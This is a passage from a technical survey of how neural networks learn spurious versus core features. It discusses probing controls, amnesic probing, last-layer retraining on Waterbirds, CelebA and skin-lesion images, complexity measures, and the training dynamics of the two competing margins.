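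Kirichenko and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the same objection, retraining different numbers of layers from scratch on balanced validation images. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while retraining every layer gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A network therefore can't learn bird type from the balanced Waterbirds images alone, so the probe's success there depends on features that the probed network already had. On CelebA, a full network can learn much of the task from the balanced images, although a linear probe can't learn image filters of its own.

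A good control also preserves any shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state into a language model will lead to a correct answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

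For Waterbirds, the equivalent would be to shuffle the bird labels among images with the same background. A probe that uses only the background would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, whatever the value of ρ.

### Whether the output depends on the decoded feature

A probe may pass both of these checks and still recover a feature that does not determine the classifier's predictions, as on MNIST-MNIST at ρ = 1. Successful last-layer retraining also does not show that the original last layer used the feature, because retraining replaces that layer.

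To test whether a network uses a feature, we have to change the feature and observe the output. Shah and colleagues randomised one feature of the input at a time. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead removes the feature from the network's activations and measures how its behaviour changes.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers often remove only the direction that the probe found. For a probe with unit-length weights w, this replaces the activations h with h − (h·w)w. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can be misleading. Suppose a representation stores the same feature twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover y perfectly. If later layers use only the second coordinate, the output doesn't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude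 that the network never used the feature.

Jiang trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then used the procedure from amnesic probing, which fits a probe, removes its direction and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the number of removed directions reaches a limit.

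On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. The random comparison is essential because the procedure removed 100 of 128 dimensions on the third task, and random removals on that scale eliminated between 31% and 64%.

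These tasks had no competing spurious feature, so the results are about the method, not classifiers such as those trained on Waterbirds. Accuracy can also be too coarse to measure how such classifiers use a feature. In the opening example, erasing the bird coordinate changes every output but no predicted label.

### Retrained classifiers on medical images

Higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining likewise does not prove that the new classifier has stopped using the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined this in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* on the ISIC collection of skin images, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones.

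The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 16,359 images and refitted its last layer using a validation set with 60 images from each group. There were no malignant images with patches, so they made 60 for validation and 479 for testing by pasting patches onto malignant images.

| Group | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
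| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM. Retraining raised that group's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, a gain of about 21 points. But after retraining, a different group, benign lesions without a patch, had the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group, and by that definition it rose by about 13 points.

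Class activation maps, which show where the entries of the representation respond most strongly, were then used to look for the image regions that influenced the output. In some benign images, the retrained classifier concentrated on the lesion but still responded to the patch. Retraining had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the removed entries responded mainly to patches, and some of the retained ones responded only to lesions. Other retained entries responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. A last layer can change the weight of such a mixed entry but can't separate the two features within it.

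Le and colleagues offer two explanations. Logistic regression may be a poor way to select entries that encode only the core feature, or the spurious correlation may have too badly damaged the representation that ERM learned. They caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets. The maps are also weaker evidence than an intervention would be, because the experiment did not compare outputs for the same image with and without its patch.

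The balancing may also have introduced a new spurious feature, the difference between real and pasted patches. All the patches on malignant images were pasted and all those on benign images were real, so the retrained layer could have learned to tell them apart. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. A classifier that simply treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant images with patches than on those without.

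If individual entries mix the two features, the repair may have to change earlier layers. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) switched off about half the weights of a trained network, choosing them so that images with the same spurious attribute would no longer cluster in the representation. They then fine-tuned the rest. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 34.4% to 75.1%, close to the 77.7% that last-layer retraining achieved with them. They conclude that a trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only the features that define the label. But the fine-tuning may have changed the features, so the accuracy does not show that such a subnetwork existed beforehand.

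### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can fail even when the representation fully determines the feature. For example, if the core feature is the XOR of two independent random bits and the representation contains both bits, the best linear probe is right only 75% of the time, while a probe with a small hidden layer could recover the feature perfectly.

A more powerful probe makes a failure more informative but a success less so, because such a probe can learn the task itself, as the low selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's larger probes shows. Hermann and Lampinen's non-linear probes decoded the hard feature only slightly better than linear ones. This makes it less likely that the feature was present in a form that linear probes miss, but doesn't rule out a form that the non-linear probes couldn't learn either.

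One of Jiang's runs shows that a network can still perform a task after a linear probe can no longer detect the feature. In a model that tracked whether a count was odd or even, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but did not reduce the model's own accuracy. This was a single run, and Jiang leaves open whether the information survived in non-linear form. This is hard to test because, as Jiang notes, earlier work on non-linear erasure found that hiding a feature from one kind of non-linear probe did not hide it from another.

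Last-layer retraining can use information about the core feature only if it is linearly decodable. The last layer is linear, so if no linear probe can separate the classes, no choice of final weights can either, even if the representation contains the information. Retraining earlier layers might still make it linearly decodable.

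## How complexity and correlation decide which feature wins

In the earlier experiments, both a classifier's use of the core feature and a probe's success in recovering it depended on how much harder that feature was to learn than the spurious one. Researchers often explain this by saying that neural networks prefer simple features, but that explains little unless we can measure simplicity independently of which feature the network used. We also need to know how much extra simplicity makes up for a weaker correlation with the label. A classifier with two weights can show this trade-off.

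### A race between two weights

Let each input have two coordinates, β_c y for the core feature and β_s a for the spurious one, where the βs are the strengths of the signals. (The opening example had β_c = 1 and β_s = 3.) A linear classifier with weights w_c and w_s outputs w_c β_c y + w_s β_s a. Suppose both weights start at zero and training minimises the logistic loss. As with the probe in the opening example, each weight first grows in proportion to the average of y times its coordinate, which is β_c for the core weight and β_s(2ρ − 1) for the spurious one. The spurious weight therefore grows faster when

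β_s(2ρ − 1) > β_c.

At ρ = 0.95 the factor 2ρ − 1 is 0.9, so a spurious signal 1.12 times as strong as the core signal is enough.

The label depends on each weight multiplied by its signal, so signal strength counts twice. At the start of training, minority examples move to the wrong side if β_s²(2ρ − 1) > β_c², which is an easier condition to meet.

| ρ | Strength ratio β_s/β_c above which the spurious weight grows faster | Ratio above which minority examples start on the wrong side |
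|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

When the correlation is weak, the classifier favours the spurious feature only if its signal is several times stronger than the core feature's. Above ρ = 0.9, almost any advantage in strength is enough.

Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition of this form for very wide networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026). Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training, which makes the mathematics manageable. They also assume that separate sets of weights process the core and spurious parts of the input. Their condition looks identical to the first inequality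 above, but their βs are strengths in the kernel. In the two-weight model these equal the squares of the signal strengths, so their condition corresponds to the last column of the table. They prove that when it holds, the expected output initially has the correct sign for majority examples and the wrong sign for minority ones.

In a more general version, the strengths of the background and the bird vary from example to example. The loss on a minority example then rises at first only if its background is strong enough relative to its bird, so a network may learn early on to classify a clearly visible duck in front of a faint forest.

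Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds. Its outputs for the backgrounds of landbirds on land converged much faster than its outputs for the birds alone. But they treat the two strengths as unknown, so this result does not test whether the inequality predicts which feature a network learns first. They also used separate difficulty scores for bird and background to select 10% of Waterbirds. Ordinary training on that subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.91%, compared with 81.15% for class-balanced training on the full set.

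The growth condition also applies only at the start of training. At any ρ below 1, the two-weight classifier eventually turns towards the core feature, as the probe in the opening example did.

### Predictivity and availability

Testing whether an easy feature can beat a more reliable one requires setting ease and reliability separately. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this with artificial data. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it indicates the correct label, written ρ for the spurious feature. Its availability is whatever makes a model use it more than its statistical value would justify. The core feature is the more predictive of the two, but its predictivity is 0.9, so neither feature defines the label perfectly.

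They generated each input as follows:

1. Draw one number per feature from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ gives higher predictivity: 1.28 gives 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85.
2. Multiply each number by an amplification factor and by that feature's own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
3. In some experiments, pass the result through layers of a random network, which makes the number harder to recover. They call this nesting.
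4. Add the two vectors.

Amplification and nesting change availability but not predictivity.

Some reliance on the spurious feature is correct here, because that feature carries information the core feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier, found by linear discriminant analysis. They set the correlation between the features within each class to 0.6. At ρ = 0.85, the ideal weight on the spurious feature is then about 0.4 times the weight on the core one.

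They then tested each model on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two features, including ones that are rare in training. A model's reliance score is its agreement with a rule based only on the spurious feature minus its agreement with a rule based only on the core feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its shortcut bias is its score minus that of the ideal classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, an eight-layer perceptron relied more on the one with more amplification. With enough amplification, it relied more on the spurious feature even when that feature was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. In a further test, where the spurious feature had 64 times the amplification of the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased. The experiment also varied width, but the researchers describe a trend only for depth.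 Nesting the core feature more deeply than the spurious one also increased the bias.

Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. This is consistent with the race between two weights, in which a linear classifier favours the stronger signal, because that race concerns early training. These data vary in only two directions, and a linear model can offset a feature that is 64 times larger by giving it a weight 64 times smaller, so its best fit is the same at any amplification. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier remained biased because it could use its noise coordinates to memorise the minority examples.

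For infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ affects the output more. This product is the average of y times the feature, so it also determines which weight grows faster at first in a linear classifier trained on these data. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, an amplification ratio of 1.24 is enough to favour the spurious feature. The derivation assumes that examples within a class barely vary and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It gives the direction of the bias but not a usable estimate of its size, because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of Hermann and colleagues' sensitivity measure.

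The researchers also tested availability in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The network was biased towards the larger shape. When the spurious shape was four times as large as the core one, the network favoured the spurious feature even if it was less predictive.

In experiments on Waterbirds, the bird's predictivity was held at 0.99 while the background's was varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with conflicting features fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey raised accuracy on these images. Changes to the background also mattered when only the last layer of a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 was trained, so that the correlated data could affect only the final weights.

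Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird, which may be true of their ResNet-18 but not of every network. Kirichenko and colleagues got nearly the same results with a pretrained ResNet-50 when they swapped the roles of bird and background. Pretraining on ImageNet may have made the birds more available, so a feature's availability has to be measured for each network.

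### Five measures of complexity

Amplification can measure how hard a feature is to learn only when an experimenter has built the data. Researchers have proposed other measures, and experiments on competing features have used five of them.

| Measure | A feature is simpler if | Prediction | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Fewer cuts separate the classes | The network relies on the feature with the fewest pieces | Slab coordinates; digits paired with vehicles, without a calculated complexity |
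| Decodability before training | A probe recovers it more accurately from an untrained network | It remains the more decodable feature after training | Images combining shape, texture and colour; bit strings |
| Parity length | The rule involves fewer bits | The network learns it with less data or training | Artificial bit strings |
| Leading eigenfunctions of the NTK | Its labels match the patterns that the kernel learns fastest | The network learns it sooner and relies on it more | Gaussian clusters, Patched-MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA |
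| Description length | The network learns it from fewer examples | The network uses it until there are enough data to justify a more complex rule | A modified Colored MNIST |

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) suggests that such measures all reflect the information needed to describe a function, and that they probably agree closely outside specially constructed data. They can disagree on constructed data. Multiplying a coordinate by 64 does not change the number of linear pieces, but it made Hermann and colleagues' networks rely on that coordinate more. Decodability before training cannot rank two features if both start at chance. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature started at chance, and longer parities probably would too.

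Most of these predictions are about which feature a network uses, and the tests measured the network's output. The exception is decodability before training, which Hermann and Lampinen used to predict what a probe would recover after training.

### Leading eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel

The NTK has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs over the data, each with an eigenvalue λ. For an infinitely wide network trained with squared error, the error along each pattern decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. Doubling λ therefore halves the time needed to learn a pattern.

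Lim, Kim and Moon's *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (February 2026) applied this to linear networks and data that fall into clusters. Each cluster represents a combination of label and spurious attribute, and the majority clusters contain most of the examples. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, a cluster with share π of the examples, centre at distance m from the origin and average variance v has eigenvalue v + πm². After training with squared error, the weight along its direction has size πm/(v + πm²). The majority clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues and, if all the centres are equally far from the origin, larger final weights.

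More spread within clusters reduces the spurious feature's advantage in learning speed but increases its advantage in final weight. Suppose each majority cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each minority cluster 2.5%, with every centre at distance 1. If v is 0.04, the majority eigenvalue is about 8 times the minority one, and the majority weight is 2.4 times as large. If v is 0.001, the eigenvalue ratio rises to 18, but the weights differ by 4%. So a spurious feature can be much faster to learn and still have hardly any advantage at the end of training. Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence on variance in a small ReLU network, whose decision boundary shifted with cluster size only when the clusters were spread out. They criticise the small-variance assumption in Hermann and colleagues' theory for this reason.

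Sagawa, Puli and their colleagues attribute a classifier's reliance on the spurious feature to training that maximises the margin. One proposed remedy penalises large outputs so that training no longer does this. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty grows, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss approaches the decision boundary of one trained with squared error. That boundary can still favour the spurious feature, so controlling the margin removes only one cause of the problem.

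For real networks, Lim and colleagues define a feature's availability as the alignment between its labels g and the kernel K computed from the network:

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. In the two-weight model, the spurious feature scores higher than the core feature exactly when β_s > β_c, at any ρ below 1. The comparison therefore separates availability from correlation strength, as Hermann and colleagues intended.

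In a two-layer network on Patched-MNIST, where a small patch in the corner of a digit image is the spurious feature, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, spurious labels that the researchers had chosen by hand to match the network's test predictions had higher availability than the true labels. This shows that what the network learned aligned well with its kernel, which is a weaker result than predicting in advance what it would learn. The researchers also report that the availability measure can miss one spurious feature when a stronger one dominates.

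### Description length and the amount of data

None of the inequalities so far includes the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, a paper from March 2026, bring it in by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the corrections it needs. The total cost in bits is

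L + N × b,

where L is the length of the rule and b is the average cost of correcting each label. The theory predicts that a network will behave like the rule with the lowest total. A short, inaccurate rule is cheapest when N is small, and a longer, more accurate one becomes cheapest as N grows. The switch comes at

N* = (L_core − L_spurious) / (b_spurious − b_core).

If the core rule is always right, b_core is zero. The spurious rule is right with probability ρ, so correcting it takes −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per label, or 0.286 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.081 at ρ = 0.99. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious rule, the switch happens at about 3,500 examples for ρ = 0.95 and 12,400 for ρ = 0.99. These sets contain about 175 and 124 minority examples, so the minority count varies much less than the total. At ρ = 1 the spurious rule needs no corrections, so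 the switch never happens.

The same calculation suggests why Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured an easy feature that was right 80% of the time over a hard one that was right 90% of the time. The hard feature saves about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits over their 256 training examples. If the hard feature took over 65 bits more to describe than the easy one, the easy feature would give the shorter total description.

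To estimate L for a neural network, Marty and colleagues shuffle every feature except one, so that only that feature predicts the label. They train networks on increasingly large parts of these data and measure each network's loss on the next part. L is the sum of these losses minus the total loss the fully trained network would have had on the same parts. A feature is therefore simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. According to the theory, pretraining helps because a pretrained network already contains part of the description, so fine-tuning needs fewer examples to learn a complex feature.

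More data can also make a network rely less on the core feature. In the modified Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is a simple spurious one. The images come from several environments, and colour relates to the label differently in each. Some versions add a watermark, a pattern of pixels drawn from a separate collection for each environment. A network that memorises these patterns can identify the environment and predict the training labels better than it could from the digit alone, but this approach may fail in a new environment.

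In the test without useful watermarks, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had many. In the watermark test, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training-set sizes, then fell as networks came to rely on the watermark. Limiting the data in that test preserved reliance on the digit, the core feature, because the network had too few examples to learn the complex spurious rule based on the watermark. Together, the two tests imply that an intermediate range of training-set sizes favours the core feature.

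Marty and colleagues compared the predicted and observed switching points while varying how predictive and how complex the features were. The correlation was 0.976. Noisier colours brought the switch to the digit forward, and a larger collection of watermarks delayed the switch away from it. (One of the paper's captions says that greater complexity makes the switch earlier, which contradicts both the text and the formula.)

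This is the closest numerical agreement for any of the five measures, but it comes from one family of altered digit images. Shuffling one feature while keeping another is easy in those images and much harder in ordinary photographs. The theory also compares rules that each use a separate set of features, whereas the trained networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other and used both near the switching point.

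### Noisy parities in perceptrons and Transformers

The description-length formula includes the number of training examples but not the number of training steps. Paren's experiments, published in October 2026, show that the number of steps can determine whether more data helps. Each feature is a parity with d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. The network has to learn which half matters from 70 possibilities for d = 8 and 924 for d = 12, so longer parities are less available. Paren sets predictivity separately by making the feature uninformative or wrong in some examples.

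With 10,000 training steps, a three-layer perceptron reliably learned noiseless parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. A small Transformer did best with 8,000 examples and worse with more. When every training batch contained new examples, the Transformer learned 8-bit parities but stayed at chance for 12 bits. The table gives its accuracy on an 18-bit parity, first with 10,000 steps and then with a number of steps proportional to the number of examples.

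| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Proportional steps: training accuracy | Proportional steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

When the number of training steps was fixed, the Transformer memorised the smallest training set and failed to fit the largest. When the steps increased in proportion to the size of the training set, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy. So the prediction that more data leads to more complex features held for the Transformer only when it also trained for longer. The advantage of smaller sets with fixed steps differs from the protection that Marty and colleagues describe, because Paren's Transformer had no complex spurious rule to avoid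 and learned more slowly from varied examples.

As predictivity fell, the perceptron often memorised the noise, while the Transformer was more likely to learn the parity. But the Transformer's accuracy dropped more than the perceptron's as the parity grew longer. Larger training sets widened both differences.

Paren also trained the networks on several features at once. One test paired an 8-bit feature with predictivity 0.85 with another feature whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case.

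A harder test combined five short parities of predictivity 0.6 with one perfect parity. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training data but used the perfect feature poorly once it reached 10 bits. When the weak features had 2 bits each, both used it poorly only once it reached 14 bits. Making the spurious features simpler therefore made the core feature easier to learn, whereas a preference for the simplest feature would suggest the opposite. With new examples in every batch, the perceptron improved, but the Transformer often did worse.

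Paren varied width by a factor of 20. Wider perceptrons and Transformers generally learned longer parities within 10,000 steps. The narrowest perceptron, with about 2,000 weights, learned parities of up to 18 bits when every batch was new, while the narrowest Transformer, with about 40,000 weights, struggled with 8 bits. Width did not make up for the Transformer's slow training on varied data. A Transformer with twice the width, trained for twice as many steps on 240,000 examples, did worse than the smaller one trained on 8,000.

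These comparisons do not isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron and used a different learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Paren chose the sizes so that neither model would succeed or fail on everything, and warns against treating the results as a direct comparison between the two. The width experiments used a single feature that defined the label. They show that a wider network can learn a more complex feature in the same number of steps, but not that it would rely on that feature over an easier spurious one.

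## How the core feature is learned while the spurious one dominates

A probe fitted at the end of training can't show when a network learned the core feature, or whether it was still learning it when training stopped. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) therefore measured, at regular intervals throughout training, how closely the network's output agreed with the core and spurious features and how well a linear probe could recover each feature. With unlimited data, their networks learned the core feature, but a simpler spurious feature delayed that learning, sometimes for a long time.

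### Boolean data with adjustable difficulty

Each input is a list of bits with values +1 or −1. The core function depends on one set of c bits and defines the label. The spurious function depends on a separate set of s bits, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The experimenters sample inputs so that the two functions agree with probability ρ.

Qiu and colleagues used two families of functions, parities and staircases. A parity is the product of bits that are each ±1, and knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it. A staircase is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, with zero counted as positive. A network can learn x₁ first and build on it to find x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃. The computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, but for a staircase it grows only polynomially. They consider staircases more representative of real data, partly because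 the loss curves for the two look more alike.

The main network had one hidden layer of 100 units. Each training batch contained 64 new examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Core correlation measures how much the classifier uses the core feature. It is the share of balanced test examples on which the output agrees with the core function minus the share on which it disagrees, so a value of 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy. Decoded core correlation measures how well the core feature can be decoded from the hidden activations. It is the same calculation applied to the output of a logistic regression fitted to those activations on group-balanced data.

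### What delays the core feature

Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs that a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The strength of the spurious correlation, ρ, made little difference up to about 0.8, after which the delay grew steeply. Even at ρ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly.

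The decoded core correlation was consistently higher than the core correlation, and the gap was widest early in training. A probe could therefore recover much of the core feature while the classifier's output still followed the spurious one. At that stage, the classifier would fail on minority examples, but refitting its last layer would already help.

Limited data could turn a delay in learning the core feature into a permanent failure. When the network trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples instead of an unlimited supply, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. Results varied much less between runs on staircase tasks.

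Qiu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on a version of Dominoes in which cars and trucks were always the core feature and the spurious half varied in difficulty. At ρ = 0.95, harder spurious images reduced final performance less. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were less sensitive to the difficulty of the spurious feature and to ρ. The researchers caution that these pretrained networks often have a very high decoded core correlation from the start, which makes it hard to see how a network first learns the feature.

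### Why the spurious feature comes first

The theory covers parities and analyses training in stages, each with its own assumptions. At the start, the network outputs zero for every input, so all examples have equal weight in the gradient. A hidden unit whose initial weights are all +1 is active when most of the input bits are positive. How strongly a parity affects that unit therefore depends on how strongly the parity correlates with the majority vote of the n input bits.

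Let ξ_k be the coefficient of a k-bit parity when the majority vote is written as a weighted sum of parities. The extra gradient on a relevant bit, compared with an irrelevant one, has size

(ρ − ½) |ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1)| for a spurious bit, and

½ |ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)| for a core bit.

The coefficients shrink by a factor of roughly √n for each additional bit in the parity, so a shorter parity has a much larger gradient. For example, with 21 input bits, a 4-bit spurious parity, a 10-bit core parity and ρ = 0.9, the formulas give a spurious gradient about 16 times as large as the core gradient. The two gradients would be equal only at ρ ≈ 0.52.

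Suppose the network has now learned the spurious function and nothing else. The output that minimises the logistic loss is

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times the spurious function,

which corresponds to predicting the spurious label with confidence ρ. At ρ = 0.95 the output is ±2.94.

The rest of the network can still learn the core function, but more slowly. In logistic regression, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Before training this is ½ for every example. At the spurious-only optimum it is 1 − ρ for majority examples and ρ for minority ones. Multiplying by the sizes of the groups gives ρ(1 − ρ) for each, or 2ρ(1 − ρ) in total. Compared with the original ½, the core gradient has been multiplied by

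4ρ(1 − ρ),

which is 0.36 at ρ = 0.9, 0.19 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99.

In the proof, both groups contribute equally to the gradient, so it points in the same direction as it would on balanced data but is smaller. In this model, learning the spurious feature therefore slows learning of the core feature without misdirecting it. A simpler spurious feature causes a longer delay because the network learns it sooner, which starts the slowdown earlier.

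The factor may also explain why the delay grew so suddenly with ρ. If the core feature's learning time is inversely proportional to its gradient, the delay is a factor of 1.04 at ρ = 0.6 and 1.6 at ρ = 0.8, but 2.8 at ρ = 0.9, 5.3 at ρ = 0.95 and 25 at ρ = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes, that the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient only above some value of ρ and that spurious neurons are harder to unlearn when ρ is high. The gradient threshold can't be the main cause when the spurious parity is much shorter, because in the 21-bit example the threshold is near 0.52, far below 0.8.

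### Two competing margins

To describe the later stage, Qiu and colleagues assume that the network splits into two parts whose outputs add up. One part outputs γ_c times the core function and the other γ_s times the spurious function, where γ_c and γ_s are the core and spurious margins. Majority examples then have a total margin of γ_c + γ_s and minority examples γ_c − γ_s. With φ for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the average loss is

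L = −ρ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − ρ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s).

The paper finds the best spurious margin for each core margin numerically. It can also be derived exactly, and the derivation leads to a correction of the paper's text. Setting the derivative of L with respect to γ_s to zero gives

ρ (1 + e^(γ_c − γ_s)) = (1 − ρ)(1 + e^(γ_c + γ_s)).

At γ_c = 0, the solution is the log-odds log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), in agreement with the spurious-only optimum. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls steadily. Minority examples switch from wrong to right when the two margins are equal. Substituting γ_s = γ_c turns the condition into 2ρ = (1 − ρ)(1 + e^(2γ_c)), so the switch happens at

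γ_c = ½ ln((3ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ)).

When the core margin is below this value, the best spurious margin exceeds it and the classifier gets every minority example wrong. At ρ = 0.95 the threshold is 1.81, a margin at which the core part alone would classify every example correctly with 86% confidence. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be zero in a network that has already learned the core feature quite well.

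| ρ | Best spurious margin at γ_c = 0 | Core margin at which minority examples become correct | Best spurious margin as γ_c grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.81 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.64 | 2.30 |

The last column is where the derivation departs from the paper. Qiu and colleagues write that γ_s tends to zero as γ_c tends to infinity. But when γ_c is large, the 1s in the condition become negligible and it reduces to ρe^(−γ_s) = (1 − ρ)e^(γ_s). The best spurious margin therefore tends to

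½ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

which is half the log-odds. It vanishes only in relation to the core margin, which keeps growing.

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the spurious feature survives training. Qiu and colleagues say it survives because real training stops after finitely many steps, before γ_c can become infinite. But under their loss, the spurious margin would persist however long training continued, unless ρ were 0.5.

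The slow-down in core learning also eases over time. With γ_s at its best value, the core gradient starts, at γ_c = 0, at 4ρ(1 − ρ) times its uncorrelated value. As γ_c grows, this factor rises to 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), the square root of its starting value. At ρ = 0.95, the factor rises from 0.19 to 0.44, which is consistent with the paper's observation that the slow-down matters less late in training.

The loss has no term for memorisation, which suits experiments where every batch is new. On a fixed training set, an overparameterised network can memorise the minority examples. Their errors then no longer push it towards the core function or limit the growth of the spurious margin. This may partly explain why the network sometimes never learned the core feature when data were limited.

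### Core neurons and spurious neurons

The assumption that the network splits in two comes from experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Late in training, they could sort almost all hidden units into "spurious neurons", with larger weights on the spurious bits, and "core neurons", with larger weights on the core bits. The spurious neurons had acquired their weights early and mostly kept them. The core neurons had not responded strongly to the spurious bits at the start, and they developed their weights gradually. In a four-layer network, core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

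One of the paper's lemmas shows why a spurious neuron doesn't switch to the core feature. If its weight on each spurious bit is larger than all its weights on the core bits combined, the core bits can't affect whether the neuron is active. For a fixed setting of the spurious bits, the updates to a core weight from different examples then cancel out, because no single bit of a parity predicts the label, so the neuron's gradient on the core bits is exactly zero. The lemma also assumes that the core part has the same margin on every example.

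Qiu and colleagues infer from the lemma that a small network might never learn the core feature, because spurious neurons take up capacity and stop learning anything else. A wide network is more likely to have units left over that can still learn the core function. Extra width would help in this respect, whereas extra size hurt in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments because the models used it to memorise minority examples. Qiu and colleagues did not test their inference by varying the width. Chou and Hoang's later results are compatible with it, since at high ρ their larger transformers often learned the true rule and their smallest ones did not.

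The evidence of separation is weaker for image networks. Qiu and colleagues fitted separate last layers for the core and spurious features, then counted the entries of the representation to which each layer gave substantial weight.

| Dataset | Entries used for the core feature | Entries used for the spurious feature | Entries used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
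| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

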